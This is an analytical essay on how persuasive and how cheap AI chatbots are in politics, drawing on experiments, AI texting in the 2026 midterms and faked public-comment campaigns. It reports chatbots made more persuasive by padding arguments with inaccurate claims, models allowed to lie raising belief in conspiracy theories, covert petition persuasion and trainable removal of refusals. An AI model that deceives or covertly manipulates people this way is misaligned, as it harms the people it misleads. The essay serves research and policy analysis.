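The American effect was about four times as large as the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier experiments, which used other people in other years. AI's advantage was smaller in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned some people to talk to a chatbot and others to watch a campaign video, both in favour of lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5, so the chatbots were about one and a half times as effective. The video may well have been more effective per minute,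 because it lasted a minute at most, whereas the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts in experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. To find strong opponents for the AI, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policy questions and research them for about eight hours each on full pay. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers won up to £1,000.

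All figures below are points on the 0 to 100 scale. In the coached debaters' row, the last column uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment, so the row adds up to a different total from the others.

| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
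| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. The AI was more persuasive on all ten policy questions and with nearly every kind of listener, though its lead was smaller among people who already knew the subject well.

Human talent made less difference than one might expect. Champion debaters beat people picked at random by 3.6 points, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters. The experienced canvassers did about as well as amateurs who had won a few rounds of an online tournament. Drago and Laine describe a patron who struggles to tell a good speechwriter from a bad one, but that difficulty would matter little in this kind of work.

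Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. Some of these opponents must have started just below the midpoint of the scale, and a few would probably have crossed it without any persuasion. The difference between AI and humans is therefore more informative than the 48 per cent.

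### The number of claims

When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' speed and message length, its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's persuasiveness comes from the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. Across their groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down cut its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but cut its scores for how enjoyable and how understanding it was by only 6 or 7.

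On this evidence, the AI beat the debaters largely by typing faster. In the experiment, the humans also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, so a human campaigner with ready answers might do better. A campaigner on the telephone might also do better, because people speak much faster than they type, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

The earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also linked persuasion to the number of claims, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Lin's team stopped their chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland, according to Polskie Radio.

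Chen, Kalla and Le doubt that this is conclusive, because a model forbidden to mention facts could become worse at conversation generally. When they reused the instruction to provide information, it brought no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude a little but hurt GPT-5, whose effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the techniques chatbots used in 4,790 conversations. Using sources and numbers had no clear relationship with persuasion. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative, was associated with the largest changes, but a chatbot may be more likely to do this once someone has already changed their mind.

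The number of claims probably explains much of the persuasiveness of the models that Hackenburg's teams used, but the pattern won't necessarily hold for other models. Anyone who wants the best results from a new model will have to test it, which costs money and favours organisations that run many conversations.

### Whether the claims have to be true

In the experiments with 19 models, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed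 at the outset. The team also estimated that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

David Rand, a senior author on both 2025 papers, gave Science News this explanation: a chatbot that has to keep supplying facts runs out of good ones and turns to worse ones. On this account, false claims are padding. They don't persuade better than true ones, and when the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods without changing more minds. But false claims don't persuade less either, as listeners can hardly tell them from true ones. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion.

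An AI can win support for a cause that has few true facts in its favour if it is allowed to invent some. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that promoted it as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and a later correction undid the increase in belief.

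This suggests one way the same dollar could buy different amounts of influence for different causes. A tobacco company denying the link with cancer would be at a disadvantage against a children's hospital if both had to use a truthful model. The disadvantage would be much smaller with a model that freely makes things up. Audiences apparently can't enforce truthfulness, so that falls to whoever trains the model or writes its instructions. One recent commercial model in the experiment, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but a buyer with an open model could train such refusals away.

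Lin's team told their chatbots to rely on facts, yet in all three countries the ones that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the experiments, quotes two commentators who suspect that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge.

### How quickly the effect fades

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in their views. In September 2026 the team that had compared AI with human experts had 2,782 of its participants rate the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

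| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Margin of error for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect had shrunk by about 85 per cent, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought that AI's effect might fade faster than the humans' because its long, rapid messages might leave people no time to weigh the arguments. They saw no sign that it did.

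Most of the loss seems to happen early. The effect fell by about 60 per cent in the first month. If it had kept falling at that rate, only about 1 per cent would have remained after five months and almost none after ten. The 14 per cent that did remain suggests that a small part of the change is fairly durable. However, this comparison combines two experiments with different models, and the lower end of the margin of error is close to zero.

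Changes in how people feel about others may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think. They felt warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards, but most of that warmth was gone within a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) likewise found that a single conversation with AI produced only a short-term change. These attitudes have built up over years, and after the experiment people return to the same news and friends.

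Timing therefore matters to a buyer almost as much as the size of the effect. A campaign that talks to voters in the week before a ballot measure needs the change to last only until they vote. A food company that wants people to feel comfortable with an additive for the next ten years would have to keep persuading them, or use a brief shift in opinion to secure something longer-lasting, such as a regulation. The courses for federal judges were much harder to arrange, but Ash and colleagues estimate that the effect on the judges' votes in labour and environmental cases did not fade.

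### From opinion to action

A signature or donation counts even if the person later loses interest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who discussed real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The AI had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this purpose. Signing meant going to a separate page and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

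These are large effects, and unlike most of the figures above, they are shares of people. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differs detectably from zero. However, all eight strategies raised the share of people who signed by 16 to 24 percentage points, and this narrow range makes the finding less decisive because a correlation would be hard to detect.

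Other results make it more convincing. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. People who said they had learned a lot had often changed their opinion, but they were no more likely to have signed. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation.

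A campaign can therefore use AI to gain thousands of signatures while hardly changing what the public thinks. The signatures would be genuine, so this isn't astroturfing. But an official who watched the petition grow might well conclude that opinion had shifted, when the campaign had only prompted existing supporters to sign.

Donations follow a similar pattern. In the Save the Children experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised 14.7 pence more of each £1 bonus than the canvassers did. It got more people to give, and its donors gave more each. It had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked for petitions. The effect was no longer detectable months later, so the charity would have kept the first donation but had to ask again for a second.

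All of these actions required little money or effort. Someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus, or signs a petition when a window opens in front of them, would not necessarily change their vote or set up a monthly donation.

### Outside the paid survey

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to have the conversation. Outside an experiment, most people would never have started it, and what it costs to get them to do so is a separate question. Participants also filled in the questionnaire right after the conversation, with no chance to hear the other side, ask a friend or forget. In Lin's experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although that can't explain a difference that lasts ten months. And people who sign up for online surveys may be more open to discussing politics with a stranger than people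 who don't.

The experiments mostly tested one conversation on each subject, whereas many people talk to a chatbot every day. Repetition could in principle make the effect much larger. If a monthly conversation added 12.9 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total would level off at about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before. This estimate is surely too high, because the second conversation would repeat many of the arguments from the first, and people who already agree have less room to move.

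*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the first good evidence on repeated exposure to AI persuasion in conditions close to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effects on the share of people who changed sides on a yes-or-no question were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

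An effect as small as 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero when the participants are divided among three groups. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics. The experiment doesn't show how eight weeks of open persuasion would affect people willing to receive it. The policy may also have rarely come up, in which case the participants received very little persuasion. But the same would be true of most people's ordinary use of a chatbot.

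Tadepalli argues more broadly that persuasion by AI has had no visible effect outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now buy it. This is reasonable evidence against enormous effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody randomly assigns real campaigns to use AI, and a shift of a point or two in an election couldn't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

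Kalla's result also makes a slanted chatbot look less valuable to its owner than Potter and colleagues' experiment suggested, since their participants spent the whole conversation on the candidates. A chatbot that only made political remarks in passing might shift opinion on an issue by a point, which would still be a million people for every hundred million users if the effect is real and carries over. To get anything like the 21 points, it would have to start political arguments, which users would notice because they had come for help with something else, such as a recipe.

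## What a changed opinion costs when attention must be bought

A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience. Everyone else has to pay to reach people, and that payment affects the price of a changed opinion as much as the quality of the argument does. If it costs c dollars to get one person to take in a message, and the message persuades a fraction e of those people, each changed opinion costs c/e dollars. A message that costs 5 cents per person and persuades one person in a thousand therefore costs $50 per changed opinion.

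Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 study supplied the figure of 73 people out of 8,253, tried to estimate both the cost of finding listeners and the share of them persuaded, for a chatbot and for ordinary advertising. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, so their estimates of persuasiveness may be out of date. Their estimates of the cost of finding listeners depend much less on the model.

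### How the estimate works

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, to watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or to watch something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support by nearly 16 percentage points immediately. The researchers estimated that about 5 points of the gain remained after five weeks for both.

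The following March they compared the newer model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, testing 5,267 people on three issues. The chatbot did a little better on the minimum wage (12.5 points against 9.7), about the same on tuition fees (20.3 against 19.1) and worse on which restrooms transgender people may use (6.0 against 9.8). Across the three issues combined, the share of people won over did not differ.

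Because the effects were so similar, the comparison depends on the cost of exposure. Campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that a thousand views of an unskippable YouTube advertisement had recently cost about $50, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that in real life the advertisement would have only a hundredth of its effect in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points instead of 5. At that rate, one viewer in 2,000 would change their mind, so each changed opinion would cost about $100.

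For the chatbot they tried three ways of finding people to talk to, and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| Where the listeners came from | Cost per conversation | Price per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

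The middle row understates the price because it counts anyone who wrote a single message. Requiring two messages raises the price to about $73, so the dollar bought almost nothing. Most people who took up the offer wrote nothing to the chatbot. The team paid for 168 gift cards and got 102 conversations.

All these prices are also for something less than a vote. Chen and colleagues speak of votes, but they measured support for a policy in a survey, which is easier to win. The price also depends on the survey question. Across their three questions about immigrants and college, the chatbot's lasting effect ranged from about 4 to 7 points, which would put the price of the unpaid Meta conversations between $53 and $102.

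### The discount on advertising

The ranking of chatbots as cheaper than advertising depends almost entirely on the assumption that only a hundredth of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much would survive. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14, and Chen and colleagues used the lowest. The table shows the results for the other answers, and for a price of $8.10 per thousand views, the top of the range Google gives.

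| Share of the survey effect that survives | Effect per view | Price at $50 per thousand | Price at $8.10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | 0.05 points | $100 | $16 |
| 14% (median) | 0.7 points | $7 | $1.20 |
| 60% (highest) | 3 points | $1.70 | $0.27 |

At the median, where advertising keeps 14 per cent of its survey effect, it costs about $7 per person persuaded and the ranking reverses. Advertising is cheaper per person persuaded than all three kinds of chatbot conversation once it keeps a little over 2 per cent of its survey effect.

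Chen and colleagues had reasons for being so severe. Field experiments on campaigns usually find very little, and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. A more recent case supports them. AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment in Texas during the 2024 election, in which messages meant to build trust in elections failed to raise conservative voters' general confidence in them. Similar messages had produced large effects in surveys. And an effect of 0.7 points from one advertisement, still there five weeks later, does look high beside Kalla and Broockman's guess that a campaign contact before a general election persuades one voter in 800. (At one in 800, the advertisement would cost $40 per person, which is still less than the chatbot.)

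The advertising estimate has other weaknesses. The 5-point effect comes from the three-minute video, but the price is for an ordinary advertising slot, and nobody followed up the people who saw the shorter advertisements. The experts' percentages also refer to the day after viewing, so applying them to the five-week figure assumes that the two kinds of loss multiply.

Discounting an advertisement's effect by 99 per cent and a conversation's not at all seems hard to defend. Someone who chooses to write to a chatbot is at least reading the replies, so a conversation probably loses less of its effect outside the survey than an advertisement does, but it must lose some. Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta engaged less than the paid survey-takers on whom they had measured the effect. If only half the effect survived, the $74 would become $147. The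 Prolific price needs the least discount because it covers the same sort of people as the experiment, but a campaign can't win an election by persuading only people who take paid surveys.

So the study doesn't establish that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertising. Advertising is probably cheaper, but its real effect is so uncertain that chatbots could turn out to be cheaper.

### What cheaper models would save

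Each conversation cost $3.68, of which computing made up 5 cents. Nearly all the money went to Meta for showing the invitation to people, most of whom ignored it. If the AI had been free, the price per person persuaded would have fallen only from about $74 to $73.

The cost of running models has been falling very fast, but it was already a tiny part of the cost of changing an opinion when attention must be bought. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that AI makes influence cheap.

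The large saving came earlier, when software replaced the person doing the talking. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their listeners about £12 an hour and their professional canvassers £140. A typical 14-minute conversation therefore cost £2.80 for the listener's time and about £33 for the canvasser's. Removing the canvasser cuts that total by more than nine tenths. If the speaker also earns £12 an hour, removing the speaker cuts the total by half. An organisation that used to pay people to hold conversations can now get many more conversations for the same money, which is a gain in convertibility. But the gain happens only once, and advertisers don't share in it, because an advertisement never needed a separate speaker for each viewer.

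A more persuasive model would help more than a cheaper one, since doubling the effect halves the cost of each changed opinion. The evidence that newer models are much more persuasive is mixed. The newer chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested were clearly more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but their average effects, 20.3 points on tuition fees and 13.6 on the minimum wage, were hardly larger than those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the new gap came from lower figures for the advertisements (13.5 and an estimated 5.9), and this comparison is weak evidence because the samples differed. To match advertising at $7 per changed opinion, a conversation that costs $3.68 would have to change the opinions of about 52 in every 100 people, and the changes would have to last five weeks.

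A buyer who needs people's support only tomorrow pays less per person with either conversations or advertising, because most of the effect fades within weeks. Based on the immediate effect, the Meta conversations would cost about $24 per person persuaded. Advertising would cost a little over $2 if the median expert's estimate of its effect a day later is right.

If reaching listeners costs nothing, a conversation costs only the 5 cents of computing, and each person persuaded costs $1. No plausible improvement in the model would reduce the cost by as much. The companies in this position are those whose products people already open every day to ask for something, although Kalla's eight-week experiment suggests that they would get much less than 5 points from political remarks inserted into other conversations. Some groups without much money, such as trade unions and churches, can also expect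 their members to read what they send, but most of those members probably agree with them already.

Competition between buyers may also offset part of any gain. The practitioners' $50 per thousand views is at least six times Google's own figure, and Chen and colleagues note that advertising costs more near a major election because several campaigns want the same slots. If AI made a minute of a voter's attention twice as useful, campaigns would presumably bid more for it, and some of the benefit would go to the platforms that sell it.

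### The supply of willing listeners

A price of $48 is of limited use if a campaign can persuade only a few thousand people at that price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign that talked to every one of them would gain 5,500 supporters, fewer than it would need in many contested races for Congress.

Meta reaches far more people. If the campaign showed the $1 offer to 130 million American adults, about half the country's total, and they responded like the first 8,253, it would have 1.1 million proper conversations and gain about 57,000 supporters. Chen and colleagues think this estimate may be optimistic, because a university placed the advertisements and people respond more readily to universities. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, which would produce 21,000 supporters at the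 harshest discount and nearly 300,000 at the median one.

Per person shown the invitation, the chatbot gains 0.044 points, compared with 0.05 for the video advertisement at the harshest discount. So even on assumptions that heavily favour the chatbot, it has no more effect per person than the video.

These totals also assume that the last million people cost as much to recruit as the first hundred, when they would almost certainly cost more. The people who accept an invitation to discuss tuition fees with a machine are those who enjoy such discussions, and once they have all answered, the campaign has to pay the rest more or leave them out. In terms of the slope introduced at the beginning, the next supporter may cost several times the average price, even if that average looks reasonable. The political scientist Ethan Porter told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Smithsonian Magazine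 repeats, that outside experiments it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tried anyway, mostly by text message. The companies that sell the service load a model with material the campaign has approved. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if someone answers. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes one such company, Convos, which gives its system a candidate's biography, platform and events and encourages clients to disclose the AI in the first text. Tom Carroll, a Convos co-founder, told Deseret News (2026) that voters can text the number at any time for the rest of the campaign.

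It is uncertain how many campaigns did this, partly because the clients prefer not to talk about it. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, wanted more than 100 in 2026 and had about half of those by July. People in the business told NPR that Republicans were taking up AI faster than Democrats. One unlikely user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want and told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but he did it because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

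The reach figures come from the companies and their clients, who have an interest in reporting high numbers. By July, Vector Political said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten texts or more. These claims are consistent if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

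The best-documented case came before the midterms, in the April election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). That is 0.9 per cent, almost exactly the share who wrote two messages to Chen and colleagues' chatbot for a dollar. Taylor won easily and would surely have won without the texts. If all 10,000 replies had turned into conversations with a 5-point effect, she would have gained about 500 votes.

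No one has published a reliable figure for what these conversations cost, so the price can only be estimated from an assumed rate. By the Wisconsin numbers, it takes 2,200 texts to persuade one person. That would cost $22 per person at 1 cent per text, including the cost of the AI, and $88 at 4 cents. The true price could be higher, because a reply may be a single word or a request to stop. It could also be lower, because these were undecided voters in an officially non-partisan race, who should be easier to persuade than most.

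Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a national field experiment from the 2018 midterms in which ordinary text messages, with no AI involved, raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 400 people on the list. A campaign that texts only its own supporters would need far fewer messages to gain a vote this way than Defend Our Courts needed on the generous assumptions above. Persuading a voter to switch sides moves the margin by two votes instead of one, but at these response rates a plain reminder still seems the better use of a text.

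A month after the November vote, no one had published an independent test of whether AI texting had changed votes. It looks promising because of experiments that paid participants and in which everyone had the conversation. The companies' case studies can't show whether it worked, because people who reply to a political text differ from people who don't, and their opinions would differ afterwards even if the AI had persuaded no one.

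Campaigns that text voters also face risks beyond the price of the texts. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that a chatbot may give out false information, or that someone may lead it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. A Cleveland woman who was getting up to five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed". North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the virtual assistant in the first message. Campaigns may lose some goodwill by disclosing it, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people judge outreach by AI more harshly than outreach by humans.

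### An experiment that would settle the price

The obvious experiment, texting half of a list of voters and comparing the two halves' opinions some weeks later, would need too many people. If 0.9 per cent reply and the conversation moves those people by 5 points, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.045 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small in a simple survey, researchers would need about 19 million people in each half.

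It would be better to send everyone the same invitation, then randomly assign half of those who reply to the persuasive conversation and the other half to a conversation about something unrelated. The comparison would be fair because both halves had answered the same text. Detecting a 5-point effect would take only about 1,600 responses from each half to a later survey, or about a third of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin. Researchers could then use the effect, the reply rate and the total bill to calculate the cost per changed opinion, as long as the survey came weeks later and seemed unrelated to the texts.

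That would settle the chatbot's price but not the ranking, which depends on how an advertisement affects people who half-watch it. Detecting an effect of 0.7 points would take about 80,000 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.05 points would take nearly 16 million. Asking people's opinions beforehand and choosing undecided people both reduce these numbers, but detecting the smaller effect would still be too expensive for most budgets. This is probably why twelve experts' answers differed by a factor of sixty.

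The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes roughly the right kind of experiment, a randomised trial set around Brazil's October 2026 elections. People who distrust the electoral system have short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp, the country's main messaging service. The trial measures trust and belief in conspiracies rather than votes. It would be far easier for a texting company than for a university to run a version that measures votes, because the company already has the lists, the replies and the software. It would only have to give some of the people who write back a chat about something else, as a control group.

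## Whether automated lobbying and generated comments pass for public support

Chen and colleagues estimate that changing one person's opinion with a chatbot costs roughly $50 to $75, and the person may well change back. A buyer who only needs officials to believe that the public agrees can forge letters from the public for less.

Officials make it easy to pass off generated comments as public support because they ask for opinions. An American federal agency that wants to change a rule normally has to publish the proposal and accept written comments from anyone. British departments hold public consultations on new laws, and legislators watch their inboxes. In each case, a position gains legitimacy when more people seem to hold it.

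### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies extra for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's investigators concluded nearly 18 million of them were fake.

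Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. That is 49 cents each, or 47 cents if we include the half a million fake letters the campaign sent to Congress. Faking a supporter therefore cost about a hundredth as much as winning one with a chatbot.

The sponsors had ordered comments from people who agreed to send them. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes how the industry group hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm. The firm promised to find these people online and claimed to have found more than 1.5 million, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband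 companies knew about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs. Six contractors later paid settlements totalling about $5 million. The last three paid $615,000 of this, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023), and the sponsors paid none of it.

So 49 cents was the price of a forged comment sold as genuine. Deliberately forging comments can cost much less. A 19-year-old student in California used an automated script to send more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and a source that investigators never identified sent another 1.6 million fakes on the same side. Together they sent about 9.3 million fake comments for the rules, more than the 8.5 million that a $4.2 million campaign produced against them. Money gives a buyer little advantage when anyone can submit fake comments for free.

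The Commission repealed the rules anyway. According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to provide the chairman, Ajit Pai, with "volume and intellectual cover". Pai had proposed the repeal and hardly needed persuading. If the comments helped him at all, it was as something to cite while surveys showed opposition to the repeal in both parties. Nobody can say whether the outcome would have been different without them.

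The forgery was also clumsy. Only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total. When the investigators published their findings in 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI would remove this weakness, because it can write millions of different comments that all sound genuine. The extra cost would be small. Chen and colleagues' chatbot used about 5 cents of computing per conversation. At that price, 8.5 million separate letters would cost $425,000, a tenth of what the industry group spent, and a short letter needs much less computing than a conversation.

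### Invented people, borrowed words and hidden sponsors

A comment can mislead an official about who sent it, who wrote it or who organised it. AI affects the writing most, and that is often the least dishonest of the three. A tenant who asks a chatbot to write up a real objection does not mislead anyone about what tenants think. Submitting a thousand comments in the names of people who never agreed to send them is fraud, even if a person typed every one.

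| Case | Did the people agree? | Whose words? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Mostly not | A few texts, repeated | An industry group, for 8.5 million comments |
| UK vaping consultation, 2023 | Three quarters of responses came from bots | None, only ticked boxes | Unknown |
| Australian vaping reforms, 2023 | Apparently | Partly an industry template | The tobacco and vaping industry led the campaign |
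| Southern California gas appliances, 2025 | Disputed | A platform with AI writing tools | Undisclosed |
| Paramount merger, 2026 | Visitors to a website | The website's AI tool | Undisclosed |

The British case is the clearest example of invented people. In autumn 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans for a "smokefree generation" and for restrictions on vaping. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials judged 90,835 to have come from automated programs. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses, and the data didn't fit the path a person would have taken through the form.

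Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later calculated how the bots would have changed the consultation's result. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their study, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more figures. Nearly all the bots answered just three questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Including them would have made it seem that 81.3 per cent of respondents opposed the restrictions, when 79.6 per cent of the remaining respondents were in favour.

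Reversing the result would have taken far fewer bots. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered that question, about 22,200 were in favour and at most 5,700 were not, so roughly 16,500 opposing fake responses would have produced a tie. At the 2017 price, they would have cost about $8,000.

The Department of Health and Social Care removed the bot responses and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check how the department had identified these responses, because it refused to release the technical data, and they couldn't tell who had sent them. They thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of organising mass responses. That record is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of who was responsible. *The Guardian* called them AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology the sender used, and a program that only ticks boxes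 doesn't need a language model.

Ireland's health department received 15,821 responses to a vaping consultation that ended in January 2024, and accepted people's word that they lived in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) quotes the department's admission that it couldn't identify any response as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments that attack renewable energy and promote fossil fuels. Some seem to use the names of people who never authorised them, and others the names of people who don't exist. The scale is hard to judge because state regulators have done little about the comments.

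The Southern California case is much less clear than the British one. In June 2025 the board of the region's air pollution authority voted on fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. Its staff expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing the plan and rejected it by seven votes to five. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, didn't say who had paid for it.

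Suspicious staff wrote to some of the supposed senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine. Five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent of the messages being unauthorised. They probably weren't random, since people who never sent a message are more likely to answer an email asking about it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates. That would imply a response rate of about 4 per cent, which is high compared with the 0.9 per cent of Wisconsin voters who replied to AI texts, but not implausible for people who had already taken part in campaigns. The authority never established that AI had written the comments.

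It is also unclear whether the messages decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced it, and the result would have been reversed if two members had changed their votes. But a board member who worried about household costs had other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026) mentions similar allegations about CiviClick in a dispute over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

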